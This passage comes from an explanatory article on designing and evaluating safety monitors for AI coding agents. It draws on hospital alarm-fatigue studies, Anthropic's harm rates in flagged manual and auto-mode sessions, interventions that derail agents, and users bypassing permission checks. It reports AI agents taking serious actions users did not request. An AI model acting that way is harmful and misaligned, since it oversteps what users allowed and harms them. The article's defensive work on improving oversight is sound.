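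The closest evidence from AI agents in ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and the gap appeared at every level of severity. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. The same model graded severity and judged how clearly the user had asked for each action.

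This measures harm directly, which few of the hospital programmes did. But the percentage of flagged sessions that were harmful doesn't give the harm rate among all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. About 6 per 10,000 manual sessions would then be both flagged and harmful, compared with 7 in auto mode, so auto mode's advantage would disappear. The advantage disappears whenever the systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

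Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode or the number of sessions. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, so each session may have more chances for a flag. If the flagging rates are similar, the advantage remains, at least for harms the systems flag. Harms they never flag are missing from both figures and could be more common in either mode.

A random sample of all sessions in each mode would remove the uncertainty about flagging, but the people who choose one mode would still differ from those who choose the other. A company about to change a default, as Anthropic did in August 2026, can deal with both problems. It can switch groups of customers in a random order, much as the Melbourne hospitals switched their wards, and compare random samples of sessions from groups that have switched with samples from groups still waiting.

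### Signs that a limit is failing

Some warning signs appear long before a company has enough harms to count.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts, but reviewers catch no more of the planted cases | Volume wasn't the problem, or distrust has outlasted it | Improve the alerts themselves before tightening the limit |
| The company learns of harms only from complaints | The monitor misses them, or nobody examines the suppressed alerts | Trace each harm through the log and check the audit |
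| The budget often runs out early | The threshold is too low, one source is noisy, or interventions cause more alerts | Find the source, and check what agents do after an intervention |
| More users switch the monitor off | The remaining interventions still annoy them or seem pointless | Ask them why, and measure harm in their sessions too |

Fewer alarms do not necessarily lead to a better response. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default alarm settings and trained staff in an intensive care unit, but alarm fatigue did not improve. At the Mayo Clinic, 37% of staff surveyed before the programme had seen alarm fatigue delay the response to an urgent situation, compared with 34% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

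One intervention can also trigger others until the monitor reaches its limit. Vasudev and colleagues allowed three interventions per run, and nearly all the damage came from those in an agent's first two steps. An early correction often made the agent abandon a right answer and change its approach, which triggered more interventions until none were left. The researchers suggest waiting to intervene until the agent has taken a couple of steps. A safety monitor could wait in this way on minor alerts, but it should still block a severe action at the first step.

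Users who switch the monitor off can distort the test. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks. If a company leaves such users out of its results, the most irritating version of the monitor will look better than it is, because harm in the sessions of people it drove away won't be counted. The company should keep every user in the group it first assigned them to, and count harm in their sessions whether or not the monitor was still on.
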